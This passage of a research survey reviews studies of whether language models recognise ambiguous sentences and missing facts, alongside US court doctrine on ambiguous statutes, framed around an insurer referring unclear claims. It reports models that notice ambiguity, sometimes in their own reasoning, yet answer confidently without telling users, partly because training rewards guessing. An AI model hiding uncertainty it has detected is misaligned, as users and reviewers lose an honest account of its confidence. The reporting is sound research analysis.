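The probes may not have detected ambiguity itself. The researchers trained and tested them on 142 variants of the telescope sentence, and the probes performed best at the last noun and the punctuation after it. In many of these variants, the last noun settles whether the sentence is ambiguous, so a probe could succeed by learning which nouns name things that people look through. Karamolegkou and colleagues suspect that the models had partly memorized the sentence, a well-known textbook example. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) offers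 broader evidence. It reports that a few units inside a model were enough to separate ambiguous questions from clear ones, and that probes using these units also worked on questions from other domains.

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. The researchers needed labeled examples to find it, and the model didn't have those examples when it answered. But ambiguity also affects models' ordinary output. Mo and colleagues had models translate each Chinese sentence into English 50 times and measured how much the meaning varied. On average, every model's translations varied more for ambiguous sentences than for clear ones. An insurer could therefore have a model decide the same claim many times and refer the claim if the answers differed, even if the model never mentioned any doubt.

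Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, compared what ten models said when asked about ambiguity with what they did when they just had to answer. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, so none is current. The test used 425 clear questions and 575 ambiguous ones, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. GPT-4.1 recognized 75.5 percent of the ambiguous questions when asked whether questions were ambiguous, but asked for clarification on 0.3 percent of them when it just had to answer. No model asked for clarification on more than 5 percent of the ambiguous questions.

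However, the models' ability to recognize ambiguity looks weaker after correcting for their willingness to flag questions as ambiguous. GPT-4.1 recognized only 48.2 percent of the clear questions as clear, which gives it an average of 61.9. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average, 62.2, which rose to 67.2 when it also saw relevant passages from Wikipedia. These models were only moderately good at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones, and they almost never pointed out the ambiguity they could detect. *Ambig-DS* (2026) found the same problem in models that carry out data analysis. Even when they noted in their reasoning that a task was open to interpretation, they almost never told the user that their choice could be changed.

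Models may appear to miss some ambiguities because the questions were mislabeled as ambiguous. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, define a question as ambiguous only if its valid answers conflict. They re-examined questions from the same source as Su and Cardie's and found 206 that, by that definition, earlier methods had wrongly flagged as ambiguous. One was about the location of the oldest bristlecone pine. Its answers name a peak, a state and a country, which can all be correct at once.

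Lee and colleagues built a detector on this principle. It first identifies garbled or unfinished questions by their form, without trying to answer them. For the rest, a language model generates up to ten candidate answers, and a second program checks whether they contradict each other. The detector outperformed earlier methods on both ambiguous and clear questions. It therefore recognized ambiguity in well-formed questions by first trying to answer them several times.

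### Newer models

None of these comparisons of clear and ambiguous sentences included a model released in 2026. The closest evidence comes from *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both released that year, on ambiguous requests. A simulated user with one intended meaning corrected the model or answered its questions. Without special instructions, both models usually tried to answer immediately.

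On trivia questions, telling GPT-5.4 to ask whenever it noticed an ambiguity reduced its wrong assumptions from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation but increased its repeated questions from 0.12 to 1.83. The share of conversations with no wrong assumptions and no needless questions fell from 32 to 25 percent. A prompt that the researchers refined by studying both kinds of error raised the share to 39 percent. The newer model thus faced much the same trade-off as GPT-4o, though careful instructions eased it. Because every request was ambiguous, the test didn't measure how often GPT-5.4 would question a clear one.

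Recent models do much better when they are told that a text is ambiguous. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) describes business tasks with exactly three planted ambiguities each. Models from 2025 were asked to name three, which told them in advance, like MacKay and Bever's readers, that there was something to find. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 96 percent of the ambiguities, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 92 percent and GPT-5.1 88 percent.

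Ekekezie gave models two competing readings to choose between. In one example, a patient's dose has already risen from 15 to 20 mg, and a draft plan would raise it to 25 mg but return to the "previous dose" if side effects occur. That could mean 20 mg, the dose before the proposed change, or 15 mg, which the patient's record lists as "previous dose". In context, it means 20 mg. GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy rose from 0.156 without reasoning to 0.942 with the most reasoning, and Gemini 3 Pro stayed above 0.94 throughout. The test covers clear cases, since one reading is right. The results suggest that recent models can choose very well between readings that somebody else has found.

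### Training that rewards guessing

Shore and colleagues suspect that models guess because training and testing reward it. They draw on an argument by Adam Kalai and colleagues that models state falsehoods partly because most tests give no credit for "I don't know". *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) explains that if a wrong answer and no answer earn the same score, any chance of being right makes guessing worthwhile.

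Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer costs c points. A model with a probability p of being right gains from answering only if

p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c / (1 + c).

If a correct answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0, a model trying to maximize its expected score should always guess when there is no penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75 percent sure. When a sentence is evenly ambiguous and the answer key accepts only one reading, the model has about a 50 percent chance of being right, so guessing raises its expected score unless a wrong answer loses at least 1 point.

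This explains why models rarely flag ambiguity, but not why they flag so many clear sentences when prompted to flag ambiguity. It also assumes that models can tell ambiguous sentences from clear ones but have been trained not to use that ability. If so, new incentives should improve their performance on both kinds of sentence; otherwise, the incentives will only make them flag more or fewer of both.

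Training experiments give some support to the first possibility. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity*, had a model rewrite questions in more specific terms. If rewriting a question made the model much less uncertain, they took this as a sign that it had perceived the original as ambiguous, and trained it to ask for clarification of such questions. They then tested it on other collections of questions. On one of them, a small model called Mistral 7B scored 83 on ambiguous questions and 71 on clear ones after this training, compared with 48 and 26 when it was only given a prompt that mentioned ambiguity. The method also beat training on a set about seven times larger that relied on human labels of ambiguity. The model's uncertainty therefore contained useful information that its answers had not reflected. However, the ambiguous test questions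 were clear ones that GPT-4o had made vaguer, so they may have been easier to spot than naturally ambiguous questions.

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) improved how a small model handles unanswerable questions while preserving its performance on answerable ones. By contrast, *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward for "I don't know" controls a trade-off between higher accuracy and fewer wrong answers. The reward could have this effect even if the model became no better at telling which questions to leave unanswered.

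Mo and colleagues compared translations by models before and after training to follow instructions, which usually rewards helpful answers. Before this training, Qwen3-8B translated one phrase as "the cat that protects its owner" 36 percent of the time and as "protect the owner's cat" 46 percent of the time. Afterward it always gave the first translation. The training reduced variety in translations of both ambiguous and clear sentences. Mo and colleagues conclude that it makes models overconfident, because the difference in variety between the two kinds of sentence shrank. But for Qwen3-14B, the difference grew in relative terms. Translations of ambiguous sentences scored 22 percent higher on the measure of variety than translations of clear ones before the training, and 28 percent higher after it, so the training did not clearly make that model less sensitive to ambiguity.

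A direct test of the explanation would train two copies of one model on the same material with different rewards. One copy would earn nothing for either a wrong answer or a flag. The other would lose points for wrong answers and earn credit for flagging ambiguous sentences, but not clear ones. Researchers would then compare the copies on clear and ambiguous sentences of kinds that neither had seen in training. Shore and colleagues predict that better incentives would quickly help models overcome the current trade-off, so the second copy should have a clearly higher average score across clear and ambiguous sentences. If it flagged more sentences but its average stayed the same, the models would lack the ability to tell the two apart.

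## Tests of language models on problems with missing information

Nobody can compute what "from" requires in the wave claim, so a tester has no undisputed answer key for scoring whether a model recognizes that the rule is unclear or decides correctly what it requires. Problems with a missing fact avoid this, because a program can either find the answer or prove that the rules and known facts don't determine one. A tester can also give a model the complete problem to see whether it can decide the case, and the same problem with a fact removed to see whether it recognizes that it can't.

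### Constraint satisfaction problems

Many of these tests use constraint satisfaction problems. Such a problem has variables, the values each can take, constraints that link them, some values that are already known, and a target variable to solve for. Suppose an insurer pays for storm damage exactly when the wind reached 55 mph and the roof was sound. With W for the wind, S for the roof and P for payment, the constraint is

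P = W and S.

If the roof was sound but nobody measured the wind, W and P could be either both yes or both no. The insurer pays in one case and not in the other, so the problem is underspecified, and the right question to ask is how fast the wind blew. If the roof was rotten, the insurer refuses to pay at any wind speed, so the problem is complete even though the wind speed is unknown.

In general, a problem is underspecified if two ways of filling in the blanks, ω₁ and ω₂, both fit the constraints and the known facts, but

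Y(ω₁) ≠ Y(ω₂),

where Y is the value of the target. The toy model's test for a hard case has the same form, with admissible readings in place of possible facts. A solver can't just look for blanks, because many of them don't affect the answer, just as the openness of "from" doesn't affect the toolbox claim.

### Solving a problem and choosing what to ask

QuestBench, the source of the example about Janet's eggs, contains problems that can be solved with one more fact. Li and colleagues built four sets of them. Each logic problem consists of rules about an imaginary person, such as "If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn", and a question about whether she has some other property. In the planning problems, the goal is to find the shortest way to rearrange a stack of blocks when the starting position is partly unknown. The other two sets contain school mathematics, written in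 words or as equations. The model has to choose a question whose answer would settle the problem. Some planning problems are already solvable, and for those the right choice is to ask nothing.

The strongest models chose correctly on more than 80 percent of the school mathematics problems. The best scores were 50 percent on logic and 47 percent on planning. A simple program that searched up to ten steps deep was right on 99.8 percent of the logic problems and 93.9 percent of the planning problems. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do, but the relation between the different abilities is still informative.

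Li and colleagues also measured how often the models solved complete versions of the problems and how well they detected that a fact was missing. For the detection test, they mixed complete and incomplete problems and allowed the model to answer "not sure". They scored detection with the F1 measure,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of "not sure" answers that concerned incomplete problems, and R is the share of incomplete problems that received that answer. The table gives the results for three models that reasoned step by step, with every score out of 100.

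| Problems | Model | Complete version solved | Missing fact detected (F1) | Right question chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 89 | 62 | 35 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79 | 59 | 37 |
| | GPT-4o | 76 | 46 | 32 |
| Planning | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 53 | 1 | 46 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70 | 15 | 34 |
| | GPT-4o | 14 | 0 | 16 |
| Equations | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 96 | 12 | 96 |
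| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 97 | 74 |
| | GPT-4o | 100 | 84 | 99 |

About 42 percent of the logic and planning problems were incomplete, so a program that always answered "not sure" would get a detection F1 of 59 (P = 0.42, R = 1). Only one of the six detection scores on these problems is higher, by 3 points. On planning, the models almost never answered "not sure", doing so in at most 4.6 percent of cases without step-by-step reasoning.

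Yet Gemini chose the right question for 46 percent of the planning problems, where its detection score was 1, and for 96 percent of the equations, where its detection score was 12. A model that can name the missing fact must in some sense be able to tell that one is missing. The results probably differ because the two tests gave different instructions. When choosing a question, the model had to consider whether it had enough information. The detection prompts for planning and mathematics asked for a solution and let the model answer "not sure" if it was unsure of its solution, but they did not mention that facts might be missing. Much of the apparent inability to detect missing facts may therefore be a habit of answering.

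Solving the complete version of a problem was often easier than choosing the right question to ask about the incomplete version, but guessing explains some of that gap on the logic problems. The complete logic problems have yes-or-no answers, so random guessing gets half of them right, while the incomplete ones offer dozens of possible questions. Planning gives a better comparison because guessing is unlikely to produce a working plan. Claude solved 70 percent of the complete planning problems but chose the right question for only 34 percent of the incomplete ones. GPT-4o scored about equally low on both.

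Li and colleagues also ran an analysis limited to problems for which a model had solved at least one complete version. On these planning problems, Claude still chose the right question only 43 percent of the time, and Gemini 52 percent. So the models often failed to identify what was missing from problems they could solve when complete. This isn't surprising, because finding the right question about the blocks can require working out the best plan for several possible starting positions. The same check is of little use for the logic problems. It excluded almost none of them, because a model that guesses yes or no on several complete versions will nearly always get at least one right.

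Models that were better at solving problems also tended to be better at choosing questions, but the rank correlations were modest, between 0.22 and 0.40. On logic and planning problems, the correlation between detecting that a fact was missing and choosing the right question was even weaker, at about 0.1. An insurer therefore couldn't assume that a model good at settling complete claims would notice what was missing from an incomplete one.

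### When several facts are missing

In the storm example, the insurer might know neither the wind speed nor the condition of the roof. If it asks about the roof first and learns that the roof was rotten, it doesn't need to ask about the wind. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* introduced MT-InfoSeek in August 2026, a set of 5,251 problems of this kind from mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. The researchers tested models including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

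On average, the models judged only 0.6 percent of the incomplete logic problems to be complete. Because every problem in this part of the test was incomplete, it couldn't measure how often the models would judge a complete problem to be incomplete.

The models were much worse at judging how many facts were missing. GPT-5 gave the right number for 93.5 percent of the problems with one missing fact, 50 percent of those with two, and 25.5 percent of those with three. When two facts were missing, models underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it.

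Naming the missing facts was harder still. For gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, it was much harder than deciding a complete case. At its higher reasoning setting, the model picked the right pair 11.5 percent of the time when told that exactly two facts were missing. When given the values of those facts, it answered 99 percent of the problems correctly. The answers were again yes or no, but guessing can't explain 99 percent. The researchers made this comparison only for open models.

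This weakness does not always show in a model's final answers. In a separate check on medical cases, a Qwen model given only part of the patient's information still chose the right answer 58 to 69 percent of the time. The model resembles the adjuster who refuses the wave claim, as a court would, without noticing that the claim is unclear.

In another part of MT-InfoSeek, models requested one fact at a time and decided when to stop and answer. The instructions told them that the initial facts were insufficient, so this mainly tested whether they could tell when they had learned enough. On logic problems with three missing facts, GPT-5 gathered enough information 95.5 percent of the time, even though it could seldom say in advance that three were missing. It didn't need to know the total, because after each reply it only had to judge whether the facts it had were enough to determine the answer.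 In 81.5 percent of cases, it kept asking after it had enough.

Gemini 3 Flash usually stopped too soon. It gathered enough information in 40.5 percent of the same cases, but gave the right answer in 67.5 percent. If it had known the answer whenever it had enough information, and tossed a coin otherwise, it would have been right in

40.5 + 59.5/2 ≈ 70

percent of cases. So most of its apparent success beyond the 40.5 percent could be luck.

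GPT-5's results suggest that the lowest grade of recognition, detecting that something is unclear, can be more useful than it seems. A system that can't list everything a claim lacks may still reach a sound decision if it keeps detecting that something is unresolved and someone answers its questions. A single referral gives it only one chance to ask. If it reports that the wind speed is missing but doesn't mention the roof, the reviewer may supply the speed and consider the matter closed.

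### Complete problems as a check on false alarms

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, tested models on both complete and incomplete problems. In one complete problem, a bicycle travels at 20 feet per minute, and the task is to find its speed in inches per second, which is 4. They made 1,311 incomplete test problems by removing either a premise or the question from complete ones. With the premise removed, the bicycle was just "traveling", at no stated speed.

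One study tested five reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1, OpenAI's o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Given only an incomplete problem, the models asked for information about 25 percent of the time. When the instructions told them to ask if they needed to, they did so about 50 percent of the time. When the problem was complete, they asked at most 8 percent of the time, and usually far less often, with or without that instruction.

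Inviting questions can bring out a model's ability to tell incomplete problems from complete ones, rather than just making it ask more often. Grok 3 mini, for instance, asked about 34 percent of one group of problems with missing premises when it saw only the problem, and 56 percent when the instructions invited questions. Both times, it asked about none of the complete problems. The average of its detection rate and its success at leaving complete problems alone rose from 67 to 78 percent. By contrast, when Shore and colleagues encouraged models to look for ambiguity in sentences, the models detected more of it but also made many more mistakes on clear sentences.

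With the instruction, Claude 3.7 Sonnet asked questions about 53 percent of the problems with missing premises in the same group and 2.5 percent of the complete ones. Referral would be worth having at this level of performance. If the model did as well on the earlier example of 1,000 claims, 50 of them hard, it would refer about 27 hard claims and 23 clear ones. More than half of the reviewer's cases would be hard, though the model would miss the other 23 hard claims. However, some of the complete problems came from a well-known public collection that the models may have seen in training, which could have made false alarms less likely.

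The models also sometimes identified a gap and answered anyway. Huang and colleagues used another model to examine the written reasoning of DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 Plus when they failed to ask about a missing premise. In about 20 percent of these failures, the models identified the need to ask in their reasoning. In about 75 percent, they focused on the gap and tried to fill it, for instance by making an assumption. When the question itself was missing, they generated a question in their reasoning more than 90 percent of the time.

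Training can make a model better at recognizing missing information while leaving it worse at solving problems. Huang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on examples that included requests for missing information, and compared it with the reasoning model that Alibaba had made from the same base. On the easier group of problems, their model asked for 78 percent of the missing premises, against 52 percent for Alibaba's. But it solved only 73 percent of the complete problems, against 98 percent for Alibaba's. Their model also asked unnecessary questions on 4 percent of the complete problems in that group, and on 13 percent in a harder group.

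### Details missing from long tasks

Agents that work for hours with little supervision have more opportunities to find that information is missing, but each question they ask interrupts someone. For *LHAW* (February 2026), researchers at Scale AI made 285 incomplete versions of office, programming and tool-use tasks by removing details. They ran agents on each version several times to see whether the missing detail mattered. A detail was critical if agents always failed without it. If agents reliably succeeded, they could evidently infer the detail, so asking about it would be a false alarm.

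On the tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on all the complete versions, partly because the researchers had selected tasks it could do. Its success rate fell to 38.7 percent when two details were removed, then rose to 80.6 percent when it could question a simulated user who knew them. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 40.3 to 77.4 percent. Asking questions recovered much of the loss, but neither model regained its original score. According to the researchers, GPT-5.2 asked too many questions and the Gemini models too few, so these newer models still tended to make different errors.

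### How far a missing fact resembles a disputed word

These tests have a reliable answer key partly because their designers excluded problems whose meaning was disputed. Li and colleagues discarded school problems that their annotators couldn't solve because the wording was ambiguous. An example in their instructions to annotators describes Josh, who buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which "increased the value of the house by 150%". If the increase applies to the purchase price, his profit is $70,000. If it applies to the price plus the repairs, his profit is $195,000. The instructions warn that judging ambiguity can be subjective, unlike checking whether a problem such as Janet's lacks a number.

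It is also much easier to show that no answer prevails in these tests. Each problem contains all the relevant rules, so if two ways of supplying the missing information lead to different answers, the known facts don't determine the answer. Two readings of "from" are weaker evidence, because a hail clause or a court ruling that nobody has considered might rule one of them out.

The lower grades of recognition are easier in these tests too, because the unknowns are already named. In three of its four sets, QuestBench gives the model a list of questions to choose from, and the rules in the logic problems mention every property of Alice that could matter. An insurance policy comes with no such list, so doing well on these tests is only weak evidence that a model can recognize when a rule is unclear, though doing poorly suggests it would have trouble.

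MT-InfoSeek suggests that ambiguity tends to be noticeable, while missing facts leave no sign. If so, models might recognize disputed rules more easily than incomplete problems. But Huang and colleagues' results, compared with the tests on ambiguous pronouns, suggest the opposite, though the models and scoring differed.

*LHAW* offers more direct evidence against the optimistic view. In one experiment, the researchers either deleted a detail or replaced it with a vague phrase such as "the file" or "an appropriate color". They found that vague phrases could be particularly difficult because agents often made confident but wrong assumptions about them, whereas agents could notice the gap left by a deletion. The wind clause in Tom's policy resembles the vague phrases, because the sentence is complete and nothing about the word "from" suggests that anything is left to settle.

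A model that does well on one kind of problem with missing facts may do much worse on another. In MT-InfoSeek, one task was to predict which stable state a network of genes would reach. Gemini 3.1 Pro gathered enough information in 91 percent of these problems when four facts were missing, but in 38 percent of logic problems with three missing facts. GPT-5 did so in 63 percent of the gene problems and 95.5 percent of the logic problems. Both kinds of problem have the same formal structure and an exact answer key, so an insurer would have even less reason to assume that a model that did well on either kind would recognize unclear claims under its policies.

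## Courts and language models applying written rules

For forty years, US federal courts often had to say whether a law was clear before they could decide a case under it. Their published opinions show how judges recognize unclear laws when the outcome of a case depends on doing so.

### Ambiguity as the first step

Chevron deference takes its name from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision. A law required permits for new or modified "stationary sources" of air pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency let states treat a whole plant as one source, so a company could replace a piece of equipment without a permit if the plant's total emissions didn't rise. The challengers argued that a single polluting component could be a source too. The Court found no answer in the law's wording or legislative history, and it accepted the agency's reading as reasonable.

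Other courts then applied the same two steps to other agencies' readings of the laws they administered. At step one, the court asked whether the law had a clear meaning, and if it did, that meaning controlled. If it did not, the court asked at step two whether the agency's reading was reasonable. *Chevron Step Two's Domain* (Barnett and Walker, 2018) explains that the court could uphold a reading it would not have chosen itself. The court was much like a claims system that decides clear cases and refers unclear ones to a person, in this case the agency. The Supreme Court thought that Congress had left unclear points for experts to settle, so a judge who found one had a reason not to settle it.

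### How often courts found ambiguity

Barnett and Walker's *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (2017) covers 1,558 agency interpretations of statutes, drawn from published federal appeals court decisions from 2003 to 2013 that mention the Chevron doctrine. The courts applied the doctrine's two steps to about three-quarters of these interpretations. They settled 30 percent of that group at step one and took the other 70 percent to step two.

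Agencies won 39.0 percent of the disputes that ended at step one and 93.8 percent of those that reached step two. Their overall success rate was therefore

(0.30 × 39.0) + (0.70 × 93.8) = 77.4 percent.

A finding of ambiguity nearly always meant that the agency won. The disputes at the two steps were different, so the gap between 39 and 94 percent doesn't measure exactly how much the finding mattered. But a judge who wanted the agency to lose had a strong reason to call the statute clear, and one who wanted it to win had a reason to call it ambiguous. The doctrine was partly meant to keep judges' politics out of such cases, but *Administrative Law's Political Dynamics*, by Barnett, Boyd and Walker, reports that several scholars have documented political influence on the appeals courts' reviews. The record therefore can't show how well judges recognize ambiguity when they have no preference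 about the outcome.

The study also can't show how often statutes are unclear. People rarely pay lawyers to dispute a plain provision, and *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* points out that some people don't sue because courts defer to agencies so readily. The study also leaves out decisions that never mention Chevron. Courts may not have mentioned the doctrine when they found a statute obviously clear, in which case the 70 percent figure is too high even for the disputes that reached these courts.

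Barnett and Walker cite a study by Thomas Merrill of Supreme Court decisions from 1984 to 1990, in which only 44 percent of the Chevron cases reached step two. That the Supreme Court found ambiguity less often than the appeals courts is surprising, because it mostly takes disputes that have divided other judges. But the periods differ, and the justices may have searched harder for a clear meaning. *The Justice Department's Two Faces on the Chevron Two-Step* quotes Justice Anthony Kennedy's 2018 complaint about the lower courts' "cursory analysis" and "reflexive deference". Without an independent way to tell which statutes were ambiguous, nobody can show whether the appeals courts found too much ambiguity or the Supreme Court too little.

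Orin Kerr examined 253 interpretations from 1995 and 1996. For 72 of them, the courts asked only whether the agency's reading was reasonable, without first deciding whether the statute was clear. Some scholars argue that this is all the doctrine ever required. Judging whether a reading is reasonable is easier than recognizing that a statute is unclear, because the agency has supplied the reading and the court doesn't have to find out whether another reasonable one exists.

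Courts that found a statute ambiguous had not always finished interpreting it. Barnett and Walker examined the 51 interpretations that courts rejected at step two. The courts cited the statute's text as a reason in 72.5 percent of these and its purpose in 47.1 percent, though judges were supposed to have consulted both at step one. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since a text can leave several readings open and still exclude the agency's. But it suggests that judges who called a statute ambiguous at step one often meant only that they had seen more than one possible reading, not that they had exhausted every argument.

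### Judges without a shared threshold

Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge and now on the Supreme Court, complained in *Fixing Statutory Interpretation* (2016) that judges have no common standard for how clear a text must be. He guessed that he called a statute clear if one reading was better by about 65 to 35. Some of his colleagues seemed to require 90 to 10, and others only 55 to 45.

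Whether a judge finds a statute ambiguous can depend more on the judge's threshold for clarity than on the statute. In a hypothetical set of 100 disputes, three judges agree exactly on how strong each reading is, and the strength of the better reading is spread evenly between 50 and 100 percent. The judge who requires 55 percent to call a statute clear finds 10 of the statutes ambiguous, the judge who requires 65 finds 30, and the judge who requires 90 finds 80. All three would pick the same reading as the better one in every dispute, so in this example they disagree only about which statutes are unclear.

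Kavanaugh proposed making less depend on ambiguity and having judges look for the best reading. A designer of a referral system can instead set one threshold for everybody. That works for a program that produces a number, but only if the number means the same thing from one claim to the next.

### Trying to decide before finding ambiguity

Courts also deferred to agencies' readings of their own ambiguous regulations, and in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) the Supreme Court made it harder for courts to find a regulation ambiguous. James Kisor, a Vietnam veteran, wanted disability benefits backdated, which depended on whether some of his service records were "relevant" under a Department of Veterans Affairs regulation. An appeals court had called the word ambiguous because neither side's reading seemed unreasonable, and had accepted the department's reading.

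In *Kisor v. Wilkie*, the Supreme Court held that the lower court had found a regulation ambiguous too quickly. Before a judge may call a regulation genuinely ambiguous, she must work through its text, structure, history and purpose as if there were no agency to defer to. If one reading is better supported, she must adopt it. She can find ambiguity only after trying and failing to decide what the regulation requires, so under *Kisor* recognizing that a regulation is unclear can't take less work than deciding what it requires.

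The appeals court reconsidered the case in 2020. Its first decision had stopped after finding two reasonable readings of "relevant", but this time the court went on to examine the surrounding text. Two of the three judges concluded that the word had only one reasonable meaning in context, so the department won without the court deferring to its interpretation. The third judge dissented, so the judges still disagreed about whether the text was clear, even after a full search for its meaning.

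*Kisor* sets how much work a court should do before finding a rule ambiguous, given the consequences of that finding. It doesn't show that judges are slow to notice an unclear word, since the first panel quickly and correctly noticed that "relevant" could be read in two ways. An insurer has no reason to require as much work before flagging a rule as unclear if the flag only sends Tom's wave claim to a reviewer.

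### One best meaning

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference. Courts must now use their own judgment about what a statute means, and they may not accept an agency's reading just because the statute is ambiguous. The majority held that every statute has a single best meaning. It also said that, after forty years, courts were no closer to agreeing on how much ambiguity was enough to trigger deference. Congress can still give an agency discretion, such as by telling it to set an "appropriate" limit, but then the statute itself gives the agency that decision, and no judge has to detect a gap.

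Taken literally, the idea that a statute has a single best meaning would rule out hard cases, because one reading would always prevail. Judges would still often be unsure which reading that is, a possibility Dworkin allows for by distinguishing uncertainty from indeterminacy. The ruling settles who has to decide, but it is weak evidence that an answer always exists. A court has to rule for someone, so it must choose a best reading even when it hasn't found a convincing one.

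A court can also find a text unclear and then, as a separate task, decide what it means. *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* describes *King v. Burwell* (2015), a case about health insurance bought through "an Exchange established by the State". The Supreme Court said that it could not call this phrase unambiguous. It refused to defer to the tax authority's interpretation because so much depended on the question, and decided the meaning itself.

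The end of Chevron is a limited warning for designers of referral systems. Referring unclear questions to agencies caused problems in the courts, partly because recognizing ambiguity nearly decided the case and partly because judges used different standards for ambiguity. An insurer can avoid the first problem by sending flagged claims to a neutral reviewer, whereas the courts sent unclear questions to agencies that were parties to the dispute.

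### Models that disagree about the same rule

AI developers also write rules for their models. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model criticizes and revises its own replies according to written principles, and a model judges which of two replies fits a principle better. Developers then use these judgments to train the model. The procedure has no step for checking whether a principle such as "minimize harm" is clear before the model applies it.

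He and colleagues turned 56 of Anthropic's principles into rules for a single reply. Five open models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, then judged whether chatbot replies in real conversations with people complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, this happened in more than 85 percent of conversations. One of these required a reply to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", and the other required it to recognize a right to equality and fair treatment.

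Such figures depend on the size of the panel, because a single dissenter is enough. Suppose a rule is perfectly clear and each of five models misapplies it 10 percent of the time, independently. The chance that they don't all agree is

1 − 0.9⁵ − 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.41.

Careless errors alone could split the panel in 41 percent of conversations, and five models answering yes or no at random would split in 94 percent. A disagreement rate above 85 percent is too high for such errors alone to explain, but one model with a strong tendency to answer "no" could produce much of it, even without reasonable differences of interpretation.

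Another likely cause is that many of the rules had little to do with the conversations, which He and colleagues chose at random, apart from filtering by language and length. A soup recipe, for example, doesn't indicate a desire to benefit humanity. One model may conclude that the recipe breaks the rule, and another that the rule doesn't apply. The rule's wording doesn't specify when it applies, which is a different problem from being unclear about what benefits humanity, and a drafter could fix it with a few words.

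The models also favored broad or narrow readings in ways that users wouldn't see. He and colleagues told each model to read the rules narrowly, then broadly. For conversations in which the two instructions led to opposite verdicts, they checked which verdict the model gave with neither instruction. All five models favored the broad reading on average, though most favored the narrow one on a few rules, including one against being harmful or offensive to non-Western cultural traditions. A developer who replaced one model with another could therefore change what the rules require in practice without editing them.

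### Agreement by instruction and by rewriting

He and colleagues tried to reduce the disagreement in two ways. First, they gave all five models the same instruction for interpreting the five rules that had divided the panel most, choosing from the twelve legal strategies behind their entropy measure. For each rule, the models disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no instruction. Almost any strategy reduced disagreement over a rule against unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

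More agreement doesn't mean that a rule has become clearer. If an insurer tells five models to read its policy narrowly, they may all refuse Tom's wave claim, and if it tells them to read broadly, they may all approve it. The entropy of their verdicts is zero both times, but the meaning of "from" is as unclear as before. An insurer that imposes one strategy has decided the claim in advance and removed the disagreement that would have shown the claim was hard.

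The other approach was to rewrite the rules. A small model proposed new wordings, and a larger one judged each under all twelve strategies. Wordings that produced less disagreement were kept. The table shows the results on 5,000 conversations not used in the rewriting. An average entropy of 0.41 would result if one strategy in twelve gave a different answer from the rest every time.

| What the original rule required | What the rewritten rule required | Entropy before | Entropy after |
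|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property | Not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
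| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Three of the five revisions replace a duty to do something with a ban. The soup recipe doesn't oppose torture, so a strict reader might say that it breaks the original rule, but it plainly doesn't promote torture. The rewriting probably removed many disputes about whether a rule applied at all. It also weakened the rule, because a reply that describes torture neutrally arguably breaks the original version and satisfies the new one. He and colleagues asked seven people to compare the versions, and for these revisions most saw no substantial change in meaning. They concede that a more consistent rule may not be the one its author intended.

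Gur-Arieh and colleagues object to treating disagreement as noise. If models disagree in 85 percent of conversations about what benefits humanity, they argue, the rule leaves the models a moral choice on which reasonable people differ. They would worry more if all the models agreed, because the choice would remain but nobody would notice it. This explains a dispute over what counts as a benefit better than noise does, but it explains the disagreement over the soup recipe poorly. Counting split verdicts doesn't distinguish the two, so someone has to read the cases.

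### Terms that models settle silently

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it "ambiguity collapse" when a model gives a single interpretation of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the debate people would normally have about it. They accept that a model often has to pick one interpretation to be useful, but they are concerned about cases where the choice matters and stays hidden.

In 2023, an Iowa school district had to remove library books that depicted "sex acts", and it asked ChatGPT about its books instead of reviewing each one by hand. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that the Bible is a borderline case because some passages allude to such acts. A yes or no answer doesn't tell the librarian that the case was close.

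In an insurance case, the federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom considered whether a contractor's cover for "landscaping" included installing an in-ground trampoline. He asked a language model and got the answer that it could. Other prompts produced the opposite answer, with an equally tidy explanation. Landscaping may mean making land attractive, maintaining plants, or altering the ground for any purpose, and installing a trampoline counts under only some of these meanings.

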